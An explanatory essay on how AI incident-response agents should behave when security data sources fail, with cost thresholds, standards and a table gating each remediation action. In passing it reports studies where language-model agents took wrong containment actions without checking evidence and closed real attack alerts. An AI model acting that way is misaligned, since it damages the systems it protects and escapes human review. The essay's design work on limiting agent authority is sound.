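# Fail-open and fail-closed design for AI incident-response agents when security data is unavailable

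## Security enrichment and the two ways an agent can fail

An AI incident-response agent is a program built around a large language model. It takes in security alerts, gathers evidence about them and, where its owners allow it, acts on the affected systems. Much of the evidence comes from outside services, such as lists of malicious internet addresses, inventories of machines and directories of user accounts. These services sometimes go down, so the agent's designers must decide in advance what it does when that happens. The agent can carry on without the missing facts, which engineers call failing open, or stop, which they call failing closed.

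These agents work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents and describes how the agents work in a loop. An agent observes the current state, picks an action such as a database query, runs it, and reasons over the result before picking the next one. The paper notes that an agent that summarises alerts carries different risks from one that changes access-control policies, and concludes that the field has built agents that can act but has not yet set limits on their authority. An outage makes this problem worse, because the agent can still act but has lost some of the facts that would justify acting.

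### One alert from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a workstation in a company's accounts department connects at ten at night to an internet address that no other machine in the company has ever contacted, and a network sensor raises an alert. The alert gives the name of the machine, the address, the time and the user account. That is too little to act on, because the address may belong to an attacker's control server or to a payroll supplier that moved its website last week. The agent therefore takes the following steps.

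| Step | Service the agent calls | What the step supplies or does | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the address | Threat-intelligence service | Reports that link the address to malware or fraud, with dates | Reads only |
| Look up the machine | Asset inventory | The machine's owner, its purpose and how far the business depends on it | Reads only |
| Look up the user | Identity directory and sign-in logs | The account's privileges and its recent logins | Reads only |
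| Reach a verdict | None: the model weighs the evidence | A conclusion with reasons | Changes nothing |
| Isolate the machine | Endpoint-security tool | Cuts the machine's network connections, except the link to the security console | Changes a system |
| Update the case | Case-management system | Closes the alert or passes it to a person | Changes a case |

Suppose every service responds. The threat-intelligence service returns three days of reports that tie the address to password-stealing malware. According to the asset inventory, the machine belongs to an accounts clerk and runs nothing that other people rely on. The sign-in logs show a login that afternoon from a country where the clerk has never worked. Each of these facts could have an innocent explanation, but together they point to a compromised machine, so the agent isolates it. The attacker loses access to the machine, and the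 clerk cannot work until someone has cleaned it.

Baez's *MCP and the Agentic SOC*, published by the log-analysis company Splunk, describes a similar sequence. An agent responds to a suspicious login on a privileged account by collecting identity information, asset context, login history, endpoint activity and threat intelligence. It then presents a conclusion and waits for an analyst to approve the response. Baez expects that organisations may in time drop individual approval for some lower-risk actions, while disabling a privileged account may always require it. The agent in the accounts-department case already isolates ordinary workstations without approval, so no analyst has the chance to notice a blank asset record, and the system must be designed to detect it.

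*Enrichment* is the set of facts that the agent adds to an alert from other sources, such as threat intelligence, asset records, identity directories or malware analysis. *Investigation* means reading and correlating data without changing any system, so it covers the three lookups and the reasoning that leads to the verdict. *Remediation* is any response that changes a system or a case, such as isolating the workstation or closing the alert. Closing the alert doesn't change any machine, but it counts because people then stop looking, and a mistaken closure can leave an intruder undisturbed for longer than a slow investigation would.

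An *enrichment outage* is any period in which a source gives no usable answer. The source may be unreachable, too slow, over its query quota, returning errors, or returning data too old to rely on. For example, an asset inventory that last synchronised in March is in an outage for a machine that changed hands in June, even if it responds to every query promptly.

### Failing open and failing closed

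Failing open means letting an operation proceed when something it relies on is unavailable, and failing closed means stopping it. Both definitions refer to an operation, and the accounts-department case shows why neither describes a whole agent well.

Suppose the threat-intelligence service times out at ten that night. The agent can still query the asset inventory and the sign-in logs. If it does, the investigation has failed open, and the main drawback is that the agent finishes with less evidence. If the agent also isolates the workstation, isolation has failed open, and the clerk cannot pay the month's wages if the address belongs to the payroll supplier. If the agent does not isolate it, isolation has failed closed, and any attacker keeps control of the machine during the outage. Which outcome is worse depends on the machine and the action.

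Closing the alert can also be a way of failing open, and it is easier to miss because the agent appears to have done nothing drastic. Suppose the timeout reaches the language model as an empty list of reports. The model treats the empty list as evidence that nobody has reported the address, classifies the connection as harmless and closes the alert. The agent has then let a decision proceed without the data it depended on. The same timeout can therefore lead to a needless isolation or a missed intrusion, depending on how the agent handles the missing data.

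The specification "a fail-closed agent" is therefore ambiguous. It could mean an agent that halts all work during an outage, including reading logs that are still available, or one that keeps reading and only refuses to isolate machines. A single door can likewise have opposite defaults for leaving and entering. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which lets people inside leave in an emergency but doesn't let people outside enter.

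An agent needs permission to read a mailbox or a personnel file. If the service that confirms this permission is down, the agent should stop the read, even if the investigation is designed to fail open. Failing open lets an investigation continue with gaps in the evidence, but it doesn't give the agent extra access.

### A conflict in usage

Vendors disagree about which behavior is "fail open" and which is "fail closed". D3 Security's *Designing an AI SOC That Fails Toward a Human*, a vendor's account of its own product, defines a fail-open system as one that defaults to the safe state when it loses confidence in its own operation. D3 argues that the safe state in a SOC is human review, so an agent "fails open" when it cannot reach a reliable conclusion and hands the case to a person. D3 applies "fail closed" to tools that return an answer even when the evidence is weak, and it blames them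 for invented verdicts and wrongly closed alerts.

The more usual vocabulary reverses these labels. An agent that passes the case to a person has stopped its own verdict and remediation, so both have failed closed. A tool that produces a verdict on thin evidence has failed open, because it let the verdict proceed. D3 may have chosen its wording because the case stays open for someone to look at, though the page traces the term to safety engineering.

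The disagreement is almost entirely about terminology. D3 Security describes an investigation engine that takes no action of its own, a rule that weak or missing evidence never closes an alert, and approval before the system acts. A designer who used the opposite labels could accept all three. The practical danger is in procurement and configuration. A customer who asks for "fail closed" and a supplier who follows D3's usage could agree on a contract and mean opposite things by the term. A requirement such as "when the asset inventory does not respond, the agent does not isolate the machine" avoids this ambiguity because it names the operation and the result.

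Here, "fail open" always means the operation proceeds, and "fail closed" always means it stops. Handing a case to a person is a consequence of failing closed.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principle

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included among their design principles the idea that a system should refuse when in doubt. They called it "fail-safe defaults" and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. They advised designers to base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion, so that nobody has access by default and the protection scheme identifies the conditions under which someone may have it.

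They gave two reasons for denying access by default. First, the designers of a large system will fail to think properly about some objects, and those objects are safer locked. Second, a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse it, which people notice quickly because they cannot get at something they need, but a faulty mechanism that excludes people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed in ordinary use.

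The distinction carries over to an agent's rules with little change. Take two ways of writing the rule for isolation:

- Isolate the machine if the asset inventory lists it as an ordinary workstation.
- Isolate the machine unless the asset inventory lists it as critical.

The two rules give the same result while the inventory is working and every machine has a correct entry. When the inventory is down, neither rule finds an entry. The "if" rule then blocks the isolation, but the "unless" rule lets it go ahead, possibly on the server that processes the company's payments. A rule that closes alerts unless the address has a bad reputation has the same defect, and during an outage of the threat-intelligence service it would close every alert it covers. Both "unless" rules fail open because of their wording, whether or not anyone intended it.

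The analogy is limited because Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with access to stored information, where a refusal keeps the information protected and causes mainly inconvenience. An agent that refuses to isolate a compromised machine leaves an attacker connected. Their argument about detection also applies better to closing alerts than to isolating machines, since a wrongly closed alert is the sort of failure that goes unnoticed, while a clerk whose machine has dropped off the network will telephone someone within minutes. The principle is therefore a good guide to writing conditions, but it cannot by itself establish that refusal is safe for every action.

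### The current standards

The Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software and hardware flaws maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, lists failing open as a weakness. Its entry *CWE-636*, "Not Failing Securely ('Failing Open')", covers products that, on an error, "fall back to a state that is less secure than other options", such as using the weakest encryption algorithm or the most permissive access restrictions. MITRE attributes the weakness to a wish to "fail functional", which keeps the product running and support costs low, instead of "failing safe".

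The entry also describes a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the recipient's port. If an attacker floods the table that matches recipients to ports, the switch may start to broadcast traffic to every port, including the attacker's. The entry suggests limiting the number of table entries for each port, so that the flood affects only one port and the others may keep working normally. More generally, MITRE advises designers to subdivide components so that a failure in one part does not affect the entire product. That advice supports deciding operation by operation. It also suggests that continuing an investigation during an outage is not necessarily an instance of CWE-636, because reading the remaining logs does not relax any protection, provided that no later step treats the missing answer as reassuring.

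The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) leaves more of the choice to the organisation. Its catalogue of safeguards, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), includes control SC-24, "Fail in Known State". Under this control, the organisation specifies which failures of which components are covered, the known state to which the system should fail, and the information the system must preserve when it fails. For the accounts-department agent, the failure might be an asset inventory that does not respond, the known state might be "reading allowed, isolation blocked", and the preserved information would be the findings so far. NIST says that preserving this information makes it easier to restart the system and return to normal operation.

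SC-24 covers the state a system fails into, while a companion control, SI-17, covers what people and systems do next. myctrl.tools' *SI-17 Fail-Safe Procedures* gives the control's text as "Implement the indicated fail-safe procedures when the indicated failures occur", with the organisation supplying the list of failures and procedures. The guidance, which also appears in Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures*, counts the loss of communications among critical system components as a failure. This would include an enrichment outage if the organisation regards the source as critical. The procedures include alerting operators and giving them specific instructions, which may include restarting the system, contacting designated staff or doing nothing. Doing nothing is therefore acceptable under SI-17, provided that the organisation chose it beforehand and operators are told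 of the failure.

A third control, SI-22, "Information Diversity", deals directly with missing data. Under SI-22, organisations identify alternative sources of information for essential functions and use them when the primary source is corrupted or unavailable. NIST accepts that an alternative may be less precise or accurate but still good enough to keep the function running in a degraded form. SI-22 leaves organisations to decide whether it is good enough to justify isolating a machine. NIST's minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 did not list any of these three controls as new or revised.

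The most recent of the general standards comes from OWASP, a foundation that publishes a widely used list of the ten main security risks in web applications. The tenth entry in the 2025 list is "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", and MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* places CWE-636 under it. Secure Code Warrior's *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025) describes the category as new and as covering failures to prevent, detect and respond to unusual situations. eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released* includes among its examples systems that "fail open" when they should deny access, and recommends designing systems to "fail closed" so that security controls stay in force under abnormal conditions.

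That remedy fits access control well, since the operation at issue is granting access. It must be narrower for an incident-response agent, because stopping the investigation would protect nothing and would leave analysts with less information. Under the *split design*, investigation fails open, so the agent keeps reading and correlating whatever data it can still reach. Remediation that depends on the missing data fails closed, which means an action gate, ordinary program code outside the language model, prevents the agent from carrying it out on its own.

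A designer has to establish which actions really depend on which data. With the threat-intelligence service down, the agent has lost its main reason for isolating the clerk's workstation. But if the endpoint-security tool had already detected password-stealing malware on that machine, the case for isolating it would be the same whatever the service returned about the address, and blocking the isolation would only give the attacker more time.

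## The cost of acting and of waiting when the data is missing

An action depends on a missing source if some result that source could return would change the decision to act. Checking this requires a rule for deciding when to act. The simplest rule uses three quantities: the probability that the attack is real (p), the harm from a wrong action (W) and the harm from waiting for a person (D).

### The threshold for acting

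Suppose an agent must either isolate a machine now or hand the case to an analyst who, we assume for now, always decides correctly. If the attack is real, the agent isolates the machine earlier than the analyst would have. If there is no attack, which has probability 1 − p, the isolation is unnecessary and costs the organisation W. The expected cost of acting is therefore (1 − p) × W.

If the agent waits and there is no attack, the analyst leaves the machine alone and nothing is lost. If the attack is real, it does damage D before the analyst gets to it, so waiting has an expected cost of p × D. The agent should act when waiting costs more:

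p × D > (1 − p) × W

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (W + D) > W, and therefore:

p > W / (W + D)

When acting and waiting would do equal harm, the threshold for acting is one half. It is near zero when the action would do little harm and the attack is moving fast, and near one when the action would do severe damage and the attack is slow.

Doctors have had this rule since the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. Substituting D for B and W for H gives W / (W + D). The original model applied when no further diagnostic information was available, as is the case for an agent during an enrichment outage.

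The medical model assumes that the probability and the costs are independent. That assumption is weaker in security. A report that ties an address to ransomware raises both the probability of a real attack and the harm from delay, so an agent that updates only the probability will be too slow to act.

D is easy to overestimate because it covers only the extra damage done while the case waits, which may be much less than the total cost of the attack. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) calculates a threshold for automatic isolation using figures from a study of the casino company MGM Resorts: $15 million to contain the attack, an expected loss of about $92.58 million, and a probability of about 0.739 that the weakness is exploitable. The resulting threshold, 0.219, is the containment cost divided by the product of the other two figures, so the paper appears to count the containment cost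 whether or not the attack is real. The rule above leaves out the cost of a justified isolation, because the analyst would have ordered it too. Lowering the probability of exploitability to 0.45 raises the paper's threshold to 0.360. With inputs this uncertain, a designer learns more from checking whether a decision holds over a range of values than from calculating one threshold.

W depends on the action as well as the machine. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) penalizes its defending agent by a machine's full availability rating for shutting it down, but by half that rating for restricting its network access. W should also include the less visible harms of a false alarm. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) lists the analyst time spent reviewing the action and operators'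 loss of trust in the system. It caps responses to false alarms at ten per simulated episode, but leaves the limits for real networks to depend on local service levels, change-control policy and analyst capacity.

### Two machines and one lookup

The following example and its figures are invented. The clerk's workstation and the company's payments server connect to the same unfamiliar address. Based on local evidence, such as the sign-in logs, the probability of an attack is 0.6 for each machine. The threat-intelligence service would normally report a hit on the address in 60% of attacks and 3% of harmless cases.

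Of 1,000 such alerts, 600 would be attacks and 400 harmless. The service would report a hit for 360 of the attacks and 12 of the harmless alerts, so after a hit p is 360/372, or 0.97. The other 628 alerts would include 240 attacks, so after no hit p is 0.38. It stays that high because 40% of the attacks come from addresses that the service does not list.

| Machine | W (dollars) | D (dollars) | Threshold | Hit (p = 0.97) | No hit (p = 0.38) | No lookup (p = 0.6) |
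|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation | 500 | 20,000 | 0.02 | Isolate | Isolate | Isolate |
| Payments server | 400,000 | 50,000 | 0.89 | Isolate | Wait | Wait |

No answer from threat intelligence changes the decision about the workstation, so isolating it is not a dependent action for that source. Isolating the server is a dependent action because a hit changes the decision.

The same figures give the value of the lookup. Without it, the agent leaves the server connected, at an expected cost of 0.6 × 50,000, or 30,000. With it, the agent isolates the server after a hit and waits after no hit. It isolates the server when there is no attack in 12 cases out of 1,000, which adds 4,800 to the expected cost, and leaves a real attack running in 240 cases out of 1,000, which adds 12,000. The total is 16,800, so the lookup saves an average of 13,200 for the server. For the workstation, the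 expected cost is 200 with or without the lookup, so the lookup saves nothing.

### When an action is dependent

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities between which a medical test is worth doing. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Similarly, a lookup can change an agent's decision only when p is within a certain range. If the lookup itself has no downside, the range for isolating the payments server is about 0.29 to 0.95. Below 0.29, even a hit would leave p under the threshold of 0.89, and above 0.95, p would stay over that threshold even without a hit. For the workstation, the range is about 0.001 to 0.06, far below the example's p of 0.6, so the lookup would not change the decision.

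Other sources supply W instead of p. Suppose the asset inventory is down, so the agent cannot tell whether an alert came from a workstation or a payments server, and that nine in ten such alerts come from workstations and the rest from payments servers. Isolating the unidentified machine has an expected cost of 0.4 × (0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 400,000), or 16,180. Waiting costs 0.6 × (0.9 × 20,000 + 0.1 × 50,000), or 13,800. A one-in-ten chance that the machine is a payments server is enough to make waiting cheaper. Isolating a workstation therefore depends on the asset inventory but not on threat intelligence, so a designer has to run the test for each pair of action and source.

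The risks are reversed when the action is closing an alert. Closing it is wrong if the attack is real, while waiting takes only an analyst's time. If a missed intrusion costs 100,000 and a review costs 50, the agent should close the alert only when the probability that it is harmless exceeds 0.9995. In the example, a clean threat-intelligence answer gives a probability of 0.62, which is far too low to justify closing the alert. Real models seem to close alerts far more readily. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models on alerts from a simulated large company and found that they removed 90% of the false alarms they saw, along with 31 to 44% of the attacks.

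### Four settings compared

During the threat-intelligence outage, an organisation could configure the agent in four ways. The table gives the combined expected cost of each for one workstation case and one server case. It assumes that stopping the investigation doubles D, because the analyst then has to start from the raw alert.

| Setting during the outage | Workstation | Payments server | Total |
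|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 200 | 160,000 | 160,200 |
| Stop the investigation as well as remediation | 24,000 | 60,000 | 84,000 |
| Investigate, but block all remediation | 12,000 | 30,000 | 42,000 |
| Investigate, and block only dependent actions | 200 | 30,000 | 30,200 |

The last row is the split design. The total would be 17,000 if the service were working, so the outage still adds 13,200 to the total under the best setting, all of it on the server.

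Acting on everything fails because of a few very expensive mistakes, and almost all of the 160,200 comes from cutting off a healthy payments server. Relying on the model to hold back is risky. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four leading models of the time on 40 simulated incidents each. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45 to 82.5% of the incidents. No model fetched trusted evidence about the target before more than 54% of its containment actions.

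The scoring in that experiment also shows how setting W too low rewards acting on weak evidence. A correct containment earned one point and a wrong one lost half a point. Ignoring a cap on the penalties and a small deduction per step, an agent seeking the highest score would act whenever p exceeded one third, far below the 0.89 threshold for the payments server. The model that took a wrong action in the most incidents had the second-highest score. Barnes warns that the score alone is not a sufficient measure for deployment.

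Stopping the investigation leaves working data sources unused. The doubling of D is a guess, but any increase in D makes stopping worse than continuing to investigate while blocking all remediation.

Blocking all remediation costs 12,000 instead of 200 for the workstation. It also sends every case to the analysts, who may not be able to keep up. In Canale's simulation, with false alarms limited to ten a day, the share of attacks found halved when the company's systems grew tenfold. If blocked actions pile up in the same queue, D increases for all of them.

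Blocking only dependent actions fails when the record of dependencies is wrong. If the designers forget to mark the server's isolation as dependent on threat intelligence, the agent cuts the server off, as it would under the first setting. If they mark everything as dependent to be safe, the agent again blocks all remediation. The record also goes out of date, for example when somebody moves the payroll software onto an ordinary workstation.

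NHI Management Group, which publishes guidance on securing machine accounts, describes similar choices for real-time detection systems. Some teams fail closed whenever enrichment data is missing. Others fail open for low-risk actions and escalate only high-impact ones. Mature teams let an incomplete signal raise the risk score without automatically blocking anything. The group says there is no universal standard, and that the choice depends on how much damage a mistake would do and how users would be affected.

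### Changing the figures

The comparison weights the workstation and the server equally, which is unrealistic because most companies have many more workstations than servers. With 50 workstation cases for every server case, acting on everything costs 170,000 and blocking all remediation costs 630,000. Acting on everything becomes the cheaper of the two at about eleven workstation cases per server case. An organisation that has seen the agent isolate hundreds of workstations correctly could easily conclude that acting on everything is the better policy, and it would be right on average until the agent reached the server. Blocking only dependent actions is still the cheapest setting, at 40,000 with the same 50-to-1 mix.

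The split design is not always the cheapest setting, though. Suppose local evidence puts p at 0.92 for the server. The action is still dependent, because a clean answer would bring p below the threshold. But isolating the server without the lookup costs 32,000 and waiting costs 46,000, so blocking the action costs 14,000 more than acting. The same happens whenever p is between 0.89 and 0.95. A designer could let the agent act in that range, but would then have to trust it to tell 0.92 from 0.85 with one of its sources missing. There is little evidence that current agents can do this, so blocking seems the better choice when a mistake costs 400,000.

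D grows with time. If the 50,000 is one hour's damage and the damage continues at that rate, then at p = 0.6 waiting costs more than isolating the server when the analyst takes longer than five hours and twenty minutes to respond. The split design therefore depends on an analyst being available. A company with no analysts on duty at night has a much larger D at 10 p.m. than at 10 a.m., and should calculate separate thresholds for day and night.

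A gentler action reduces W. The cyber-range study halved the cost for restricted network access. Doing the same here lowers W to 200,000 and the expected cost of acting on the server to 80,000, which is still more than the 30,000 for waiting. An action with a W below 75,000 would be worth taking without the lookup. Blocking the one suspicious address at the firewall might have a W that low, provided the payments don't go through that address.

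Organisations may also weigh the two kinds of loss differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues add a factor for patients who mind harm from a treatment more than harm from the disease. A company that considers an outage it caused twice as bad as an equal loss from an attacker would double W for the server, which raises the threshold to 0.94. The probability after a hit is still above that threshold, so the action remains dependent.

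The assumption that the analyst decides correctly is the least realistic, because the analyst lacks the threat-intelligence answer too. Suppose the analyst decides wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whether or not the attack is real, and that dismissing a real attack on the server costs a further 500,000. Waiting then costs 30,000 for the delay, 300,000 × e for dismissed attacks and 160,000 × e for needless isolations. At an error rate of 10%, the total is 76,000, well below the 160,000 for acting at once. The two options cost the same at an error rate of about 28%.

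Waiting for an analyst who decides by coin toss is therefore worse than letting the agent isolate the server immediately. Waiting is worthwhile only if the analyst can find out something the agent cannot, for instance by phoning the payments team to ask whether they recognise the address. Requiring approval from an analyst who has no further information may add little except delay.

### The Google Cloud outage of 12 June 2025

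Google Cloud suffered a worldwide outage because one check failed and the requests that depended on it failed too. Google's incident report, which Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces in full, traces the fault to Service Control, which helps check whether each request to a Google service is authorised and within its quota. On 29 May Google added a quota check that could not handle blank fields. Nobody noticed, because no existing policy triggered the faulty code. On 12 June a policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and made Service Control crash repeatedly.

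Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40 minutes. Most regions then recovered, but in a large US region the restarting programs overloaded their shared database, and recovery took up to two hours and 40 minutes. In a shorter report, Google (2025) said the whole incident lasted three hours and did not affect infrastructure and streaming resources already in use.

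Under the threshold rule, letting some customers exceed their quotas for an hour has a small W, while rejecting requests worldwide has an enormous D. Google reached a similar conclusion and promised to restructure Service Control so that each function "is isolated and fails open". The description of Service Control as having failed closed comes from the engineer Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, not from Google's report. Congdon supports the change if the means of failing open are "well-considered".

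His condition matters because the same system checks authorisation. Accepting a request over quota uses some of Google's computing capacity, but accepting an unauthorised one could expose a customer's data, which Saltzer and Schroeder's default of refusal is meant to prevent. The published commitment does not specify which checks will fail open. CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage* describes it only as defaulting to an accessible state, which would be a poor rule for authorisation.

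The outage also affected security teams directly. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists Google Security Operations, Google's platform for collecting and searching security logs, among the affected products. In *Google Cloud Services experiencing issues impacting GCS products*, a post on Google's security forum, community manager matthewnichols (2025) told customers they might need to reload data from 10:51 to 13:45 Pacific time. Palo Alto Networks' *App-ID Cloud Engine (ACE)* (2025) reports that a cloud service that helps the company's firewalls recognise applications had a major outage in all regions over roughly the same hours. The company linked this outage to Google's.

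An agent could thus lose its logs and its outside sources together, which NHI Management Group counts among the hardest cases. In the two-machine example, the p of 0.6 came from local evidence. Suppose that the sign-in logs are also missing and the alert alone gives a p of 0.1. Isolating the workstation still costs less than waiting, at 450 against 2,000. If the threat-intelligence service came back and reported a match for the server, p would rise only to 0.69, which is too low for the agent to isolate the server on its own.

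## Which actions may run when which data is missing

The dependence test compares one action with one source, but an agent has many possible actions and several sources that can fail. To avoid estimating probabilities during an attack, designers run the test in advance for every pair of action and source and record a rule that the action gate can apply.

### Building the table

The first step is to list the agent's possible actions, starting from the tools it can call. In *Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, the access-control vendor Permit.io advises classifying each operation separately, because a single connection to a Microsoft service may allow both harmless reads and changes to privileges. Actions that can do different amounts of harm, such as isolating a workstation and isolating a server, also need separate entries even if they use the same command.

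The second step is to list the data that each action needs. Existing playbooks contain much of this information. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria*, a set of example rules for AI agents and older response software, lets an agent isolate a machine if the endpoint tool raises a high-confidence alert and Google's threat-intelligence service counts more than ten malicious verdicts on the file. The machine must not be on a list of critical servers, its endpoint software must respond, and an analyst must approve the isolation of a production machine. Isolation under this playbook therefore needs endpoint telemetry, threat intelligence and asset records.

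Whether an outage stops an action depends partly on how the playbook combines its triggers. The isolation rule requires all of its triggers, so it cannot run without threat intelligence. The same playbook's rule for blocking an address requires only one of three triggers, so it can still run if several internal machines contact the address in a suspicious pattern, which the agent can establish without outside reports.

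The playbook also relies on "unless" rules, which let the agent act unless the target is on an exclusion list of critical servers, allowed addresses or critical service accounts. If the server list fails to load and the software treats it as empty, even critical servers pass the check. The playbook requires the agent to escalate when an isolation command fails, but it has no such instruction for a list that fails to load.

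The third step is the dependence test, in which the designer looks for an answer from the missing source that would change what the agent does. That answer would either stop an action the agent would otherwise take or justify one it would otherwise delay.

The last step is to record a rule and a reason for each pair. Three rules are enough for most purposes:

- *Allow* means the agent may act on its own.
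- *Limit* means it may take only a narrower, temporary or more easily reversed version of the action.
- *Block* means the action gate refuses and a person decides.

The table below gives one possible set of rules for the company in the earlier examples. In each column, only that column's source is missing, and the remaining evidence supports the action.

| Action | Data needed | Threat intelligence missing | Asset records missing | Identity data missing | Endpoint telemetry missing |
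|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect logs | Permission to read them | Allow | Allow | Block any read whose permission the agent cannot confirm | Allow, using other logs |
| Open a ticket | The alert | Allow | Allow, addressed to a default team | Allow | Allow |
| Isolate a workstation | Signs of compromise; a record that it is an ordinary workstation | Allow: no answer would change the decision | Block: it may be a critical server | Allow: the user's role hardly changes the harm | Allow if the tool can still carry out and confirm the isolation |
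| Isolate a server | Strong signs of compromise; the server's role | Block: a report could change the decision | Block: the harm is unknown | Block: an administrator's planned work may explain the activity | Block: the remaining evidence is too weak |
| Block an address | Reports on the address, or telemetry tying it to malware; suppliers' addresses | Limit to 15 minutes, if telemetry ties it to malware | Block: it may belong to a supplier | Allow: the decision does not turn on the user | Allow if threat intelligence reports the address |
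| Disable a user | Signs of misuse; the account's type and privileges | Allow if the sign-in logs are strong evidence | Allow for ordinary staff accounts | Block: it may be an administrator's or a program's account | Allow if the sign-in logs are strong evidence |
| Revoke sessions | The account's type | Allow: the user can log in again | Allow | Block: a program may be unable to log in again | Allow |
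| Quarantine a file | Signs that the file is malicious; the software that uses it | Limit to one machine | Block: critical software may need it | Allow | Block: the agent cannot see what uses the file |
| Delete an email | Signs that the message is malicious; the sender's identity | Limit to a recoverable quarantine | Allow | Limit to a recoverable quarantine: the sender may be a colleague | Allow: the message is the evidence |
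| Close an alert | Positive evidence of a harmless cause | Block: no answer is not a clean answer | Block: the machine may be critical | Block: the login may be stolen | Block: malware may be running unseen |

Opening a ticket counts as remediation, but an unnecessary ticket takes up only a few minutes of somebody's time. Whichever data source is missing, that is no worse than leaving an attack unreported.

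When two sources fail together, an action may be unjustified even if the table allows it when either source fails alone. For example, the agent may block an address without threat intelligence if telemetry ties the address to malware, or without telemetry if threat intelligence reports it. If both sources are missing, neither condition can be met. The action gate therefore has to check the condition in each cell, and it should apply the stricter one where two cells differ.

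Some data sources are also the tools that carry out the actions. The agent uses the same directory to look up a user's privileges and to disable the account, and the same endpoint tool to get data on a machine and to isolate it. After isolation, the playbook has the agent check that the endpoint tool lists the machine as isolated and that a test connection to it fails. If the tool accepts the command but cannot confirm the result, a person has to check whether the machine is off the network.

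### Closing an alert

In an interview with IT-Online, Sasha Slankamenac, an architect at the technology company Dariel, includes closing obvious false positives and recording the reason in the triage that AI can take over. That is reasonable while the data sources are working, but a false positive is often obvious only because a lookup returned, for example, a clean report on the address or a directory entry showing that the user is travelling.

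The dependence test identifies which reasons for closing an alert remain valid during an outage. Without threat intelligence, the agent cannot rely on "Nobody has reported this address." It can still rely on "Our own vulnerability scanner caused this alert, and a scan was scheduled for that time," because no report about the address would change that explanation. A company could let the agent close such alerts during a threat-intelligence outage, provided that the asset record identifying the scanner is available. This exception is narrow because, under the earlier figures, closing an alert required a 99.95% probability that it was harmless.

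The time needed to reverse an action should include the time needed to notice the mistake. An analyst can reopen a closed alert with one click, but people stop looking at closed alerts, so a reversibility test that ignores this delay would wrongly rate closing an alert as safe.

If an agent lowers an alert's priority far enough, or merges it into an old incident that nobody is working on, the effect is much the same as closing it. Both operations need the same rule as closure.

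### Isolating a machine

A domain controller is a server that checks logins for a Windows network. If an agent isolates one by mistake, staff across the company may be unable to log in. Before isolating a machine, the agent therefore needs an asset record showing that it is not a domain controller, even when the agent can act without threat intelligence.

The example playbook is too strict when the threat intelligence service is down. Its triggers are then incomplete, so the agent leaves a workstation connected even after the endpoint tool has detected ransomware on it. The dependence test would allow the agent to isolate the workstation.

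*Basic Endpoint Triage & Isolation Runbook*, from the same collection, has a different gap because none of its listed steps retrieves the machine's role from an asset inventory. The agent reads the case and the machine's recent activity, and can also check for known vulnerabilities and the status of the endpoint software. It then asks an analyst to confirm the isolation, so the protection for a domain controller may depend on whether the analyst recognises its name.

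An agent can still isolate some machines when the inventory is unavailable. ReliaQuest, a security company, advises customers to restrict automatic isolation to user devices. A company could keep a dated local list of these devices and let the agent isolate only machines on it. If a machine is not on the list, the agent waits for a person.

### Reads that expose data

Failing open is meant for harmless reads, but not all reads are harmless. Suppose the company's own malware-analysis system is down and the agent has a suspicious spreadsheet from the clerk's machine. The agent could upload it to a public scanning service without changing anything on the company's systems. But the spreadsheet might contain everyone's salary, and the company could not take it back. An attacker who watches public scanners for their own malware might also learn that someone has found it.

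The danger is greatest during an outage, because an agent designed to keep investigating will look for another source. Permit.io advises limiting the scope of diagnostic tools and the data they handle, since they may expose sensitive information. Instead of sending the spreadsheet, the agent could send its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file. A hash finds a match only if the service already knows that exact file, so a lookup would miss new malware. Uploading the whole file should have its own row in the table, with a rule of "block" unless a person agrees.

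### Reversibility, scope and expiry

A mistaken action does less harm if somebody can undo it quickly. Lenny Zeltser, summarising his Security Autonomy Matrix for the training organisation SANS, advises leaders to weigh how far a mistake would spread against how fast they could reverse it. His example is an agent that removes phishing emails. If the agent deletes a legitimate message, it may be lost permanently, but an administrator can restore a quarantined one. The table likewise replaces a permanent action with a reversible one when threat intelligence or identity data is missing.

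Prophet Security's *Automated Remediation in the SOC* ranks actions by how much damage they would do on the wrong target and by confidence in the detection. Removing a phishing email or blocking an inbound address ranks low because people can recover from a mistake in minutes. Revoking a session or quarantining a non-critical machine ranks higher because it interrupts a user's work. A data outage can undermine both measures. Confidence depends partly on threat intelligence, and the agent cannot tell whether a machine is non-critical without the asset record.

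Undoing an action may require the system that has failed. In the example playbook, an IT administrator re-enables a disabled account through Active Directory, Microsoft's directory service. If the agent disables an account shortly before the directory stops responding, nobody can re-enable it until the directory recovers. A designer should count an action as reversible only if it can be undone during the same outage.

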